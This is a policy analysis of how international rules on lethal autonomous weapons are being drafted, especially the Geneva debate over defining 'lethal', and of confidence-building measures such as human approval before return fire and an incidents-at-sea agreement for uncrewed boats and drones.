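The ship's defence needs an Article 36 review if its state has joined the protocol. The states that negotiated the article expected reviewers to judge a weapon by its normal use and did not require them to foresee every misuse. Normal use of an air defence includes meeting foreign aircraft, many of which now fly themselves. A good reviewer could therefore insist on knowing how the defence would respond to drones that approach radars. However, the review is about whether using the weapon would be lawful,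 and a reviewer may properly conclude that a ship can defend itself against an aircraft that appears to be attacking.

The drone may escape review altogether. It carries no weapon, and states differ on whether reconnaissance equipment counts as a "means of warfare" under Article 36. The American directive does not cover it because it is unarmed, and it is not a weapon under the Geneva text. Yet its rule about radars contributed as much to the clash as the ship's rule about firing. Any requirement that applies only to weapons will cover the ship but not the drone.

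If both navies followed American policy, the ship's defence would undergo tests against adaptive adversaries but would not need senior approval if a crew supervised it. To look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", testers might send drones that approach only to investigate, but they could also reasonably claim to have complied if they sent only attacking aircraft, with jamming and decoys.

The rules also would not reliably bring the incident to light afterwards. The December draft requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law, and the loss of an unarmed drone in peacetime, with nobody hurt, would probably not qualify. Each navy could keep its half of the record to itself, and both software rules could remain in place.

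## Should rules cover only weapons that kill, or any autonomous weapon that may behave unpredictably?

The patrol drone that flew towards the ship's radar is unarmed, so most of the rules do not cover it. They may also not cover armed machines that do not kill anyone. In Geneva, the argument about whether rules should cover such machines has centred on the word "lethal", which states put into the expert group's mandate without defining it.

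### How "lethal" changed from draft to draft

*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" because it is in the mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Panama, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary. They argued that the law of war does not sort weapons by whether they kill, and that death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a feature of it. Autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects.

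The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, first tried to satisfy both groups with a broad definition. His text of September 2025 defined "lethal" as capable of killing a person, and added that a system stayed within the characterisation even if its users only damaged objects or injured people with it. In December he removed the definition, as Acheson reported, but kept the added sentence. The GGE on LAWS therefore had a draft that covered lethal weapons even when they were not used to kill, but did not define "lethal".

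| Date | Wording on lethality |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Lethal" means able to cause death to a person; non-lethal use does not take a system out of scope |
| December 2025 | No definition; non-lethal use still does not take a system out of scope |
| 31 August 2026 | The chair proposes adding that the system engages a target "with lethal force" |
| 4 September 2026 | The adopted text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |

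On 31 August, the first day of the final session, the chair said he needed the words "with lethal force" to get a consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama's delegate asked what the words meant, and whether an autonomous weapon that attacked her would fall outside the text if she lost a limb but lived. The chair pointed to criminal law, where lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury. Ukraine's delegate added that the law of war also leaves "violence" and "collateral damage" undefined, and that people manage with common sense.

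Other states offered their own wording. China wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate worried about devices that light up or mark a battlefield, which might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. Russia preferred "lethal consequences". Brazil suggested "physical force", which would leave out systems without physical effects, and Switzerland suggested just "force". The United States had proposed "lethal force" but was open to the Swiss wording. According to a further United Nations transcript, Israel, Japan and Greece supported "lethal force" the next day, and Germany could accept it. Norway, Canada, Denmark and Belgium preferred "force". Belgium's delegate said that including "lethal" in the characterisation was already a major concession.

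Varella suspects that some governments defend the word "lethal" to delay a treaty, or to get one that covers very few weapons. China's wording would have covered very few. But South Korea and Australia also wanted the phrase "lethal force", and both accepted that a lethal system would still be covered even when its users attacked only objects.

The chair rejected China's proposal because armies use weapons for things their designers never intended. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which was also very effective against tanks. His point is fair, but treaties do define weapons by design. The CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. The weaker part of China's wording is "primarily",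 because a government could describe almost any drone as primarily a weapon against vehicles. The laser protocol avoids this problem by applying even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. Design is also a less stable test for software than for lasers, because an update can quickly give a drone new targets.

### What paragraph 25 covers

The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and criticises the adopted wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. Three sub-paragraphs qualify this:

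- Sub-paragraph A keeps a system in scope when people have set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics. It takes the system out of scope when the people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target, or specific group of targets.
- Sub-paragraph B keeps a system in scope even though people can also use it without causing loss of life.
- Sub-paragraph C leaves states free to understand or change the characterisation differently in future.

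The phrase about loss of life describes a result, even though the chair had argued against doing so four days earlier. Taken literally, it could mean that a drone becomes a lethal autonomous weapon only after it kills someone. Nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until after it has fired. Pakistan's delegate had made the same point and said it would be difficult to support wording that focused on consequences.

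On 4 September the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript. A system is therefore in scope if it could kill, whatever its makers intended and whether or not it actually kills anyone. The person who could be killed does not have to be the target, so an anti-radar munition aimed at an antenna is covered if the explosion could kill the crew underneath.

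On 31 August, Senegal's delegate asked whether systems should be excluded simply because they lacked lethal force, and the chair replied that sub-paragraph B included them. Australia and New Zealand understood the proposal differently. In their view, a system had to be capable of lethal force, and B only prevented it from being excluded when somebody used it less harmfully. The chair's statement of 4 September fits their reading, since it covers any system "with the mentioned capability", and so would exclude the systems Senegal asked about.

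The chair's reading is helpful but not very secure. The chair gave it in a formal session and invited comments, and nobody objected. But it is not part of the text, and Türkiye, the only state to speak, said for the record that the characterisation is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, as sub-paragraph C provides. If a treaty later used the same words, lawyers could consult the chair's explanation as part of the drafting history, mainly where the wording was unclear. A government that wanted a test based on purpose could also cite sub-paragraph C to reopen the question.

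Sari's main criticism is that the wording is too broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested to Sari that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. On that reading, a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The later wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may detect a target, a second may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

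Combined with the test of capability, this could bring in sensors merely because they might one day contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review them as weapons under Article 36, which Sari doubts anyone intended. The chair thought the new words meant the same as the old ones. Australia's delegate did not want the text to cover systems that only provide information to a weapon. The wider reading has some appeal for encounters, because an unarmed scout can contribute as much to a clash as the gun that uses its information. But it would be better to include scouts deliberately than through loose wording.

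Negotiators came closest to putting predictability into the characterisation when they debated the exclusion in sub-paragraph A. An operator might pick a particular truck and send a munition that could wait ten hours before attacking, by which time the truck may be parked at a market. Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a system operates, the less the operator's original assessment is worth. Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend on the circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. The chair proposed that the exclusion also require people to determine "the moment of engagement".

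Türkiye objected that this would cover loitering munitions and other weapons whose users choose the target but not the exact second of the strike. Singapore and India pointed out that nobody can specify that second even for ordinary torpedoes or cruise missiles. Britain therefore suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The objections to "moment" were right, but so was Ireland's worry. In the statement of 4 September, the chair explained the exclusion only by who determined the target and did not mention how long ago they did so.

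### Four systems

The competing wordings are easier to compare on particular machines. The four below are simplified, but engineers could build all of them now:

- an anti-personnel drone that searches for soldiers on foot and attacks them;
- a missile interceptor, such as a ship's gun in automatic mode, that fires at incoming missiles;
- an unarmed jammer that transmits noise when it detects an unfamiliar drone's radio link;
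- an uncrewed boat, without explosives, that rams other uncrewed boats.

| System | China's wording: designed primarily to kill people | Adopted text, as the chair reads it: capable of killing | Switzerland's wording: engages with force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel drone | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Missile interceptor | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Unarmed jammer | Not covered | Not covered by itself | Probably not covered |
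| Ramming boat | Not covered | Covered if it could kill someone | Covered |

The adopted text covers the interceptor because a gun that can destroy a missile can also destroy an aircraft with people in it. Czechia's delegate had asked states not to include air and missile defences automatically, and stressed the difference between setting criteria for targets and choosing a specific target. A crew that selects each missile can use the exclusion in sub-paragraph A. If the gun engages anything that matches its settings, the crew has defined only a class of targets, so the gun stays in scope.

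The boat depends on its size and speed. At 15 metres a second, a two-tonne boat has as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at about 62 kilometres an hour:

½ × 2,000 kg × (15 m/s)² = 225,000 joules

That could kill somebody in a small fishing boat. Even if the software is set to attack only empty boats, it could mistake an occupied boat for an empty one, and the owner can change its instructions. The chair rejected purpose as a test, so the rule is better read as covering the owner's boat. A toy-sized version that could only tangle another boat's propeller would probably not be covered.

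The jammer fires nothing and is not much of a weapon on its own. The words "operating together" might still cover it, for instance if it passed the direction of each signal to a missile battery that fired automatically. The American directive, by contrast, counts some jammers as weapons.

All four machines could set off an unintended clash. Interceptors have already shot down friendly aircraft. The jammer might break a foreign drone's link to its operator just before she called off an attack. The boat might ram a neighbouring country's survey vessel while an armed escort was watching. The anti-personnel drone might kill a border patrol, and the experiments on lost aircraft suggest that leaders respond much more forcefully to deaths than to the loss of equipment.

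However, a drone that looks only for people doesn't react to other machines, so it is the least likely of the four to enter a feedback loop with one. China's wording would have done little to prevent accidental clashes, because it would have covered that drone and left out the three systems designed to respond to other machines.

### The case for a rule about killing

The strongest reason for concentrating on lethality is moral. A soldier deciding whether to shoot someone can recognise the other as a human being and hold back, and can later answer for the decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, attacks a person whose body matches a profile, without anyone having chosen that person. Many people think this is wrong even if the match is correct and the attack is lawful, though they don't object in the same way to a machine that destroys a missile.

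Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a machine without fear might kill fewer civilians than frightened conscripts would. If it killed half as many, the moral objection would still stand, but it would be hard to explain to the families of the people the machine would have spared. The objection therefore does not settle whether such weapons should exist, though it does give a reason to treat attacks on people differently from attacks on equipment.

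The moral argument supports a rule about weapons that target people, whether or not those weapons are lethal. A weapon that blinded people after matching them to a profile would raise much the same objection as one that killed them. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a non-lethal weapon within the CCW. A rule about targeting people would also avoid Panama's question about the lost limb.

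There are practical arguments for leaving some systems out of a treaty. Missile defences save lives and often have only seconds to work. If a treaty covered them, governments might fear that later amendments would restrict their use, or that rivals would allege a violation whenever a gun fired at the wrong target. A treaty limited to a few alarming weapons could also impose stronger duties than one that covered jammers, guard boats and many of a fleet's sensors.

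France's delegate said that a system outside the characterisation is still subject to the law of war, so leaving it out creates no legal void. This is only partly reassuring, because the law of war contains little about collisions between uncrewed machines that hurt no civilians. Varella reported that several delegations had also stressed in 2025 that including a system does not prohibit it, since other paragraphs decide what is prohibited. This largely answers the worry about missile defences.

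The best practical argument for keeping the word "lethal" is that it makes agreement easier. The word was in the mandate, several military powers insisted on it, and any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked the report. Norway's delegate called the compromise of 3 September a "razor-thin landing zone", according to the United Nations transcript, and the room for agreement narrowed further before adoption. If Russia and the United States refused rules with a wider scope, those rules would not govern their weapons. Yet accepting the phrase about loss of life did not secure a treaty either. In November the review conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

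### The case for a rule about safety and predictability

People who want a wider rule point out that accidents can be dangerous even when no weapon is aimed at a person. If an autonomous weapon destroys another machine, a government may fear an attack even though nobody died, especially if the lost machine was guarding a submarine or an early-warning radar. Civilians may also be in danger, for example if a munition destroys a radar that guides airliners or an interceptor's debris lands on a block of flats.

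Whether a system kills also depends on how it is used. The same small aircraft can carry a camera, a net or a grenade, and a ramming boat endangers people only if someone is aboard the boat it hits. Under a rule based on purpose, inspectors would have to judge intentions, whereas engineers can at least test how a system responds to a radar beam or an approaching boat, whatever its purpose.

Opponents have a good answer, which is that predictability depends on use as well. It varies with the person predicting and with the setting, and "predictable" has no natural cut-off. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong kind of object on one mission in a thousand. Over 500 independent missions, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

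1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The weapon's owner can correctly call it predictable because its error rate is known and low, while a neighbour can correctly call it unpredictable because nobody knows which mission will go wrong, and there is a 39 per cent chance that one will. A treaty that required weapons to be "adequately predictable" without defining the phrase would let each government interpret it in its own favour.

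Negotiators could reduce this problem by regulating things people can measure, such as flight time. A loitering munition that can fly 60 kilometres in 20 minutes can strike anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If a timer stops it after two minutes, it can reach only 6 kilometres, and the area shrinks to about 113 square kilometres, a hundredth of the original. Inspectors can check a timer without agreeing on what "predictable" means. The limit gives the commander far fewer possible targets to consider, though it does not make the weapon's choice among them easier to foresee.

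A more basic objection is that a weapon can be perfectly predictable and still be wrong. Suppose a gun shoots every person who enters a marked strip of land, never misses and never fires at anything else. Its owners know it would shoot a lost child who walked in, and making it more reliable would not prevent that. A rule that required only predictability would permit this gun, subject to whatever the law of war already forbids.

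Supporters of a safety rule can fairly reply that they never meant it to be the only rule, but they then concede that predictability is no substitute for deciding whom machines may attack.

### A refusal based on reliability

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) describes how the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, an American AI company, to change the terms of use for its language model, Claude. Those terms prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let Claude control such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for this use and that the necessary oversight did not exist.

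The government responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Despite the designation, American forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran when Varella wrote in March, and would reportedly continue until they had phased it out.

Anthropic's restriction is about autonomy and oversight, so it would cover a weapon that attacked only radars as well as one meant to kill people. In that respect it is broader than the scope favoured by states that insisted on the word "lethal". But Amodei's reason for refusing would disappear if models became reliable enough and oversight improved, whereas someone who objects to machines killing people would still object. Reliability is also too narrow a standard for encounters between weapons, because a model could recognise tanks almost perfectly and still trigger an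 unfamiliar air defence on the way to them.

OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", so its effect depends on what those rules require. The American directive calls for appropriate human judgement, and in Geneva that March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. If the reported wording is accurate, the Pentagon could change what the clause means in practice by changing its own policy. A company's terms can delay a use of its model, but they don't bind its competitors.

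### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Many states and the ICRC want rules that address both killing and unpredictability. Their proposal is usually called the two-tier approach. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland's delegate summarised it on 3 September as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

The ICRC's 2021 version would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. It would limit all others to targets that are military by nature, such as warships or missiles. It would also limit the area, duration and number of their attacks, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision with the ability to intervene.

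This approach covers a perfectly predictable gun because it targets people, and a munition that attacks only equipment because nobody can foresee its effects. It still allows missile defences, within limits that their crews mostly observe already.

The line between people and objects produces some strange results. An autonomous weapon could lawfully attack a tank and kill its crew of three, but could not attack a soldier standing beside the tank, even with something that only injured him. The best defence of the distinction is that a tank is a military object whoever is inside it, while a person may be a civilian, or may be wounded or surrendering. Software finds those differences hard to recognise, and a mistake can kill someone the law protects. This is a persuasive reason to protect civilians, but a less persuasive reason to let the weapon kill the crew.

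Of the ICRC's two proposed bans, only the one on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit has made much progress in Geneva, and it appears to have survived into the final text. The December draft contained no ban on targeting people. It only included, in a list of measures that states "should" take, restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would rule out attacks aimed at soldiers. Observers asked in January for an explicit ban on anti-personnel systems, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called for states to revisit one. Armed forces that use drones against individual soldiers every day have an obvious reason to resist such a ban.

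The ICRC also wanted the characterisation to stay broad. In August the ICRC (2026) told states that they must not weaken or narrow paragraph 25, because every later provision depends on it. States then added the phrase about loss of life. If the chair's reading holds, the phrase changes little, because most machines that can destroy objects by force can also kill. If states later read it as a test of purpose or of results, the ban on unpredictable weapons and every limit on time and area would cover fewer weapons. A missile interceptor that fired on a neutral aircraft could then fall outside the rules until it was known that the aircraft had a pilot.

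Lethality is therefore a poor criterion for regulating weapons that interact with other weapons. A ban on targeting people answers the moral objection more directly, and safety requirements should apply to any autonomous system that can use force, whether or not it can kill. These rules would still exclude unarmed systems such as jammers and patrol drones with cameras. Including them in a weapons treaty would require a much broader definition of "weapon", which the states that disagreed over "lethal" would be unlikely to accept.

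## What could rival states do to make encounters between their systems safer?

Rival states could adopt confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding steps meant to make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. For example, a navy can change how its own autonomous boats behave with a software update, and two navies can agree on how their boats should pass each other without agreeing on what "lethal" means. By contrast, a treaty covering every autonomous system that can use force would take years to negotiate, and the states with the most such systems might not join.

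The value of a measure depends on which part of an encounter it interrupts, how much it reduces a state's ability to fight, whether the other side can check it, and whether it helps even if the other side does nothing.

### Changes a state can make alone

A state could require a person's approval before its weapons return fire, so that a mistaken shot from the other side need not start an exchange. This helps even if the rival changes nothing, though it doesn't prevent the rival's first shot. The rival cannot see from outside whether the weapons are set this way, and a commander can switch the setting off in a moment.

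Requiring human approval before firing would weaken some defences much more than others. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears six kilometres away, a ship's gun has 20 seconds to stop it, and a crew that had to approve each burst might be killed before it could respond. An uncrewed patrol boat can wait for approval because its owner risks only the boat. A sensible version of the rule would let any weapon shoot down an incoming missile automatically, but require approval before it fires at whatever launched the missile. This would keep most of the defence and stop the exchange from spreading automatically to crewed ships and trucks.

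In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raise the idea of a state announcing that its autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back automatically. If every state did this, none would gain by shooting, and the result could be stable.

False alarms are the problem. Suppose that two rivals' craft meet 5,000 times a year, and that each craft wrongly detects gunfire once in 10,000 meetings. With two craft in each meeting, there are 10,000 chances a year for a false alarm, and any one of them starts an automatic exchange. The chance of at least one exchange in a year is

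1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If people reviewed every alarm and caught nine in ten of the false ones, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. Automatic return fire is probably the better deterrent against deliberate attack, because an enemy cannot prevent it by jamming the operator's radio link. But human approval is the better choice on a peacetime patrol, where accidents are the bigger worry.

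Limiting where craft patrol and for how long makes encounters rarer. If each side's craft are out 80 per cent of the time, and neither side plans around the other, both are out at once 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If one side halves its patrol time, that falls to 32 per cent, and if both do, to 16 per cent. Shorter patrols leave gaps that a rival may use. Anyone with a radar can check roughly where the craft go and for how long.

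A time limit also helps to end a war. Horowitz and Scharre point out that when political leaders agree a ceasefire, they may be unable to recall an autonomous craft that is out of radio contact. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which the two armies fought after a peace treaty because news of it travelled slowly. A craft with a six-hour timer will stop within six hours of the ceasefire, even if no message reaches it.

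A cap on the number of engagements doesn't prevent the first shot, but it limits the damage that follows. An enemy who learns that a boat stops after three engagements can send three cheap decoys ahead of the real attack. Keeping the cap secret avoids this, but a secret cap doesn't reassure anybody. Even if the cap is announced, a rival can't check a limit set in another state's software. It may be able to count missile tubes, though, and a software update can't raise the limit on a boat that carries only three missiles.

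A built-in delay, modelled on the five-second trading pause of 2010, makes a weapon wait for a fixed time between selecting a target and firing. It slows a feedback loop even if only one side adopts it, since every round has to pass through both systems. In the earlier hypothetical case of half-second exchanges, the response grew 116-fold in ten seconds. If one side waits an extra five seconds before each response, an exchange takes 5.5 seconds, and at the same growth per exchange the total over ten seconds is only

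1.2684^(10/5.5) ≈ 1.5

A delay before firing assumes that the other side only reacts, and it does not slow an attacker who keeps firing regardless. A defender can usually spare five seconds against a patrol boat travelling at 10 metres a second, which covers 50 metres in that time, but a missile at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres. The delay is also useless unless somebody is watching. A rival could time a weapon's harmless responses, such as turning away, but would learn little about how long the weapon waits before firing.

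A craft could also withdraw by default when it meets something unfamiliar. This would help with opponents that the designers didn't anticipate and so never tested against. But the software has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, and learned systems can misidentify new objects with high confidence. Simple triggers are safer, such as a contact that matches nothing on file, two sensors that disagree, or a lost radio link. Rivals can easily see when a craft withdraws, and will soon learn how to make it do so. A few fishing boats with odd radar reflectors might clear a navy's patrols out of a disputed bay. A navy could accept that in peacetime if it had a crewed ship nearby to investigate.

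### Two patrol boats

Two uncrewed patrol boats, one blue and one red, approach each other head-on in water that both their states claim. They are two kilometres apart and each is travelling at 10 metres a second, so they would meet in 100 seconds. Their steering rules conflict in the way described earlier. Blue turns to starboard for oncoming vessels, and red turns towards open water, which lies to its port side. The blue boat fires a warning burst if a vessel comes within 400 metres while steering towards it, because that is how a ramming boat would approach. Both boats return fire automatically.

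With no measures in place, both boats turn towards the same side when they are a kilometre apart. About half a minute later they are 400 metres apart and still converging, and blue fires its burst into the water. Red's sensors register gunfire, so red shoots back within a second, and blue returns fire. Ten seconds later one boat is sinking and the other has summoned two more armed boats, as its software requires. The operators on shore, who got their first alarm when blue fired its first burst, have only just found the right screen. Blue's log records that red steered into its path and then shot at it, while red's log records that blue fired first.

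Suppose that blue's navy requires a ten-second delay and an operator's approval before any shot, and that its boat stops while it waits. Blue stops at 400 metres. Red moves up to 100 metres closer, then steers around the stationary boat. Blue's operator sees red turning away and refuses the shot. Neither boat fires, even though red's navy changed nothing.

Blue fares worse if the error starts on the other boat. If red's sensors mistake a wave slamming against the hull for gunfire, red fires at once, and blue's navy may lose its boat. Blue's operator can still decide whether to return fire, and she can take a minute to look at the pictures first.

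If both navies adopt the two measures, red's false alarm also goes to an operator, who can see that her boat is undamaged. Both boats stop and neither fires. They may then sit 300 metres apart for hours, because the first to leave would seem to give up its state's claim to the water. Their steering rules also still conflict, so faster boats might have collided while the operators were deciding. To prevent that, the navies need a common rule about which way to turn.

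Some invented figures illustrate how much each step contributes. Suppose an operator under pressure wrongly approves a first shot one time in five and approves return fire after a real shot half the time. The table gives the chance that a false alarm leads both boats to fire.

| Delay and approval | False alarm on blue | False alarm on red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On neither boat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
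| On blue only | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| On both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On these figures, blue's navy achieves most of the reduction alone. It also bears the risk, because red still fires at blue's boat after every false alarm.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and each side's ships and aircraft made threatening moves against the other. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies' leaders signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972, after only two negotiating sessions of nine days. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the negotiators, naval staff who kept to practical matters and avoided political attention.

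FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the terms. They include these obligations:

- Ships take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations, and use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre near each other.
- Ships that are watching the other side keep a safe distance.
- Nobody simulates an attack on the other side's ships, launches objects towards them or shines lights at their bridges.
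- Aircraft commanders use the greatest caution in approaching the other side's aircraft and ships.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. Simulating an attack includes aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes (Raynova, 2016, *Main elements of the relevant agreements*).

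The annual review meeting was useful even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the American ship *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for such incidents, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

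Lehman also observed in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He gave no counts, and better relations in the 1970s must account for some of the improvement. But relations were bad again by the time he spoke, which suggests that the agreement also helped reduce incidents. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

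The agreement has not ended dangerous behaviour. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook*, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies still held their annual review in July 2018 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2018 Statement*, 2018).

### A version for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and set up military consultations, possibly with a hotline. They also draw on prize law, which regulated how the captains of warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. Those captains spent long periods out of contact with their governments, as autonomous craft may do.

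A ban on aiming weapons would apply especially well to autonomous systems. If it covered tracking radars, it would remove the signal that set off the patrol drone in the earlier example. Other clauses need rewriting, because a pilot can follow an instruction to use "the greatest caution and prudence" but software needs a figure, such as a minimum distance of 500 metres. A fixed distance is less flexible than a good officer's judgement, but it is easier to check, since two navies could compare their craft's logs with it at an annual review.

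The idea is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on such an agreement and a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether it is feasible. One workshop participant thought that people had spent more hours on these measures that day than in all the time before. Horowitz repeated the proposal in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and suggested building on existing maritime talks between the United States and China.

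Some people doubt that the 1972 US-Soviet model would work between the United States and China. One argument collected by UNCLOS Debate, a website about the law of the sea, is that Washington and Moscow both wanted freedom of navigation, while American and Chinese interpretations of the law are irreconcilable. It adds that an agreement between navies would not cover the Chinese law-enforcement vessels, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships that cause most of the trouble. The second point is more serious for autonomous systems, because coast guards and fishing companies can operate drones too. An agreement would therefore have to cover craft according to what they do, regardless of who owns them.

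The existing agreements between the United States and China have a mixed record. They signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued. In 2014 both countries also joined the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which, according to Marine Link, covers safe speeds and distances, the words crews should use on the radio, and what to do if a ship becomes disabled. In late 2015, US officials credited the agreements with preventing any repeat of the worst encounters of 2013 and 2014. This was weak evidence that the agreements worked, because little more than a year had passed since the last of those encounters.

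### Rules, marks, zones and messages

States could also adopt parts of such an agreement separately.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Military cost | Can the other side check it? | Does it help if only one side adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Steering rules that do not fit together | Small | Yes, by watching | Yes, if the other side knows the rule |
| Marking craft as autonomous | Mistakes about who is in control | Shows an enemy which craft have no crew | Hardly | A little |
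| Exclusion zones | The encounter itself | Gives up ground | Yes, if the zone excludes all uncrewed craft | Yes, but it leaves the area to the rival |
| Hotlines | Misreading an incident afterwards | Very small | It can see whether anyone answers | No |
| Notice of exercises | Alarm at sudden movements | Reveals timing | Yes | Yes |
| Descriptions of behaviour | Tests against a wrong model of the opponent | Reveals habits an enemy can exploit | Partly | Yes, the rival can test against them |
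| Shared test standards | Faults within each weapon | Makes the enemy's weapons work better | Hardly | A little |

Rules of the road work best when nobody gains by breaking them. If two boats both want to avoid a collision, it hardly matters whether both turn right or both turn left, and a state acting alone can help by announcing which way its boats will turn. In disputed water, however, one state may want the other's boat to give way. If it knows that the other boat always gives way, it can steer its own boat straight at it. A rule that makes both boats turn is harder to exploit than one that gives either boat priority.

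States could mark each craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show how autonomous it is. A ship's crew would then know when not to expect a voice on the radio. Yet many craft switch between modes, and even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be worse than none. Signalling a craft's next move would probably be more useful. If a boat broadcasts that it is turning to starboard, the other side can check within seconds whether this is true, but it may never find out whether a claimed level of autonomy was true.

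Exclusion zones could cover demilitarised zones, airliner routes or overlapping territorial claims. They are hardest to agree on where states need them most, because withdrawing a patrol can look like conceding a claim. On the border between India and China, agreements of 1996 and 2005 did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths. So a rule that keeps certain weapons out of an area can hold without settling the dispute, even when soldiers are fighting there.

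A hotline can affect what governments do in the hour after an exchange between their systems, but it is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts ten seconds. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline dedicated to AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

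The existing hotline between the American and Chinese militaries has a poor record. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has chosen a response, which may take days. A second hotline would have the same problem. A radio link between local operators could be faster if their governments approved standard messages in advance, such as "our boat has stopped and will not fire".

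Announcing exercises in advance is easier. If a navy announces that 50 drones will take off on Tuesday, its neighbour can keep its own craft away or require human approval that day. A hostile navy could use an exercise as cover for an attack, so the neighbour will not relax completely.

States could also describe how their systems behave without handing over source code. Engineers need statements such as "Our patrol drones never come within 500 metres of a ship" to test their own weapon or to combine two proofs. A single closer approach would disprove that statement, and each encounter without one would make it more credible. Sharing test standards has a bigger drawback, because it may help a rival field weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether an enemy's good weapon is more dangerous than its unreliable one. The unreliable weapon seems worse if it patrols near one's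 own ships in peacetime.

### Cheating and outsiders

A rival can exploit restraint. In the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack. Attempts to bring them under the rules failed and led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The measures here will probably fail in the same way once a war is under way and obeying them gets people killed. They are more likely to last in peacetime, when obeying them means occasionally losing a drone. A government that requires approval before its boat returns fire can still retaliate an hour later, when it knows what happened.

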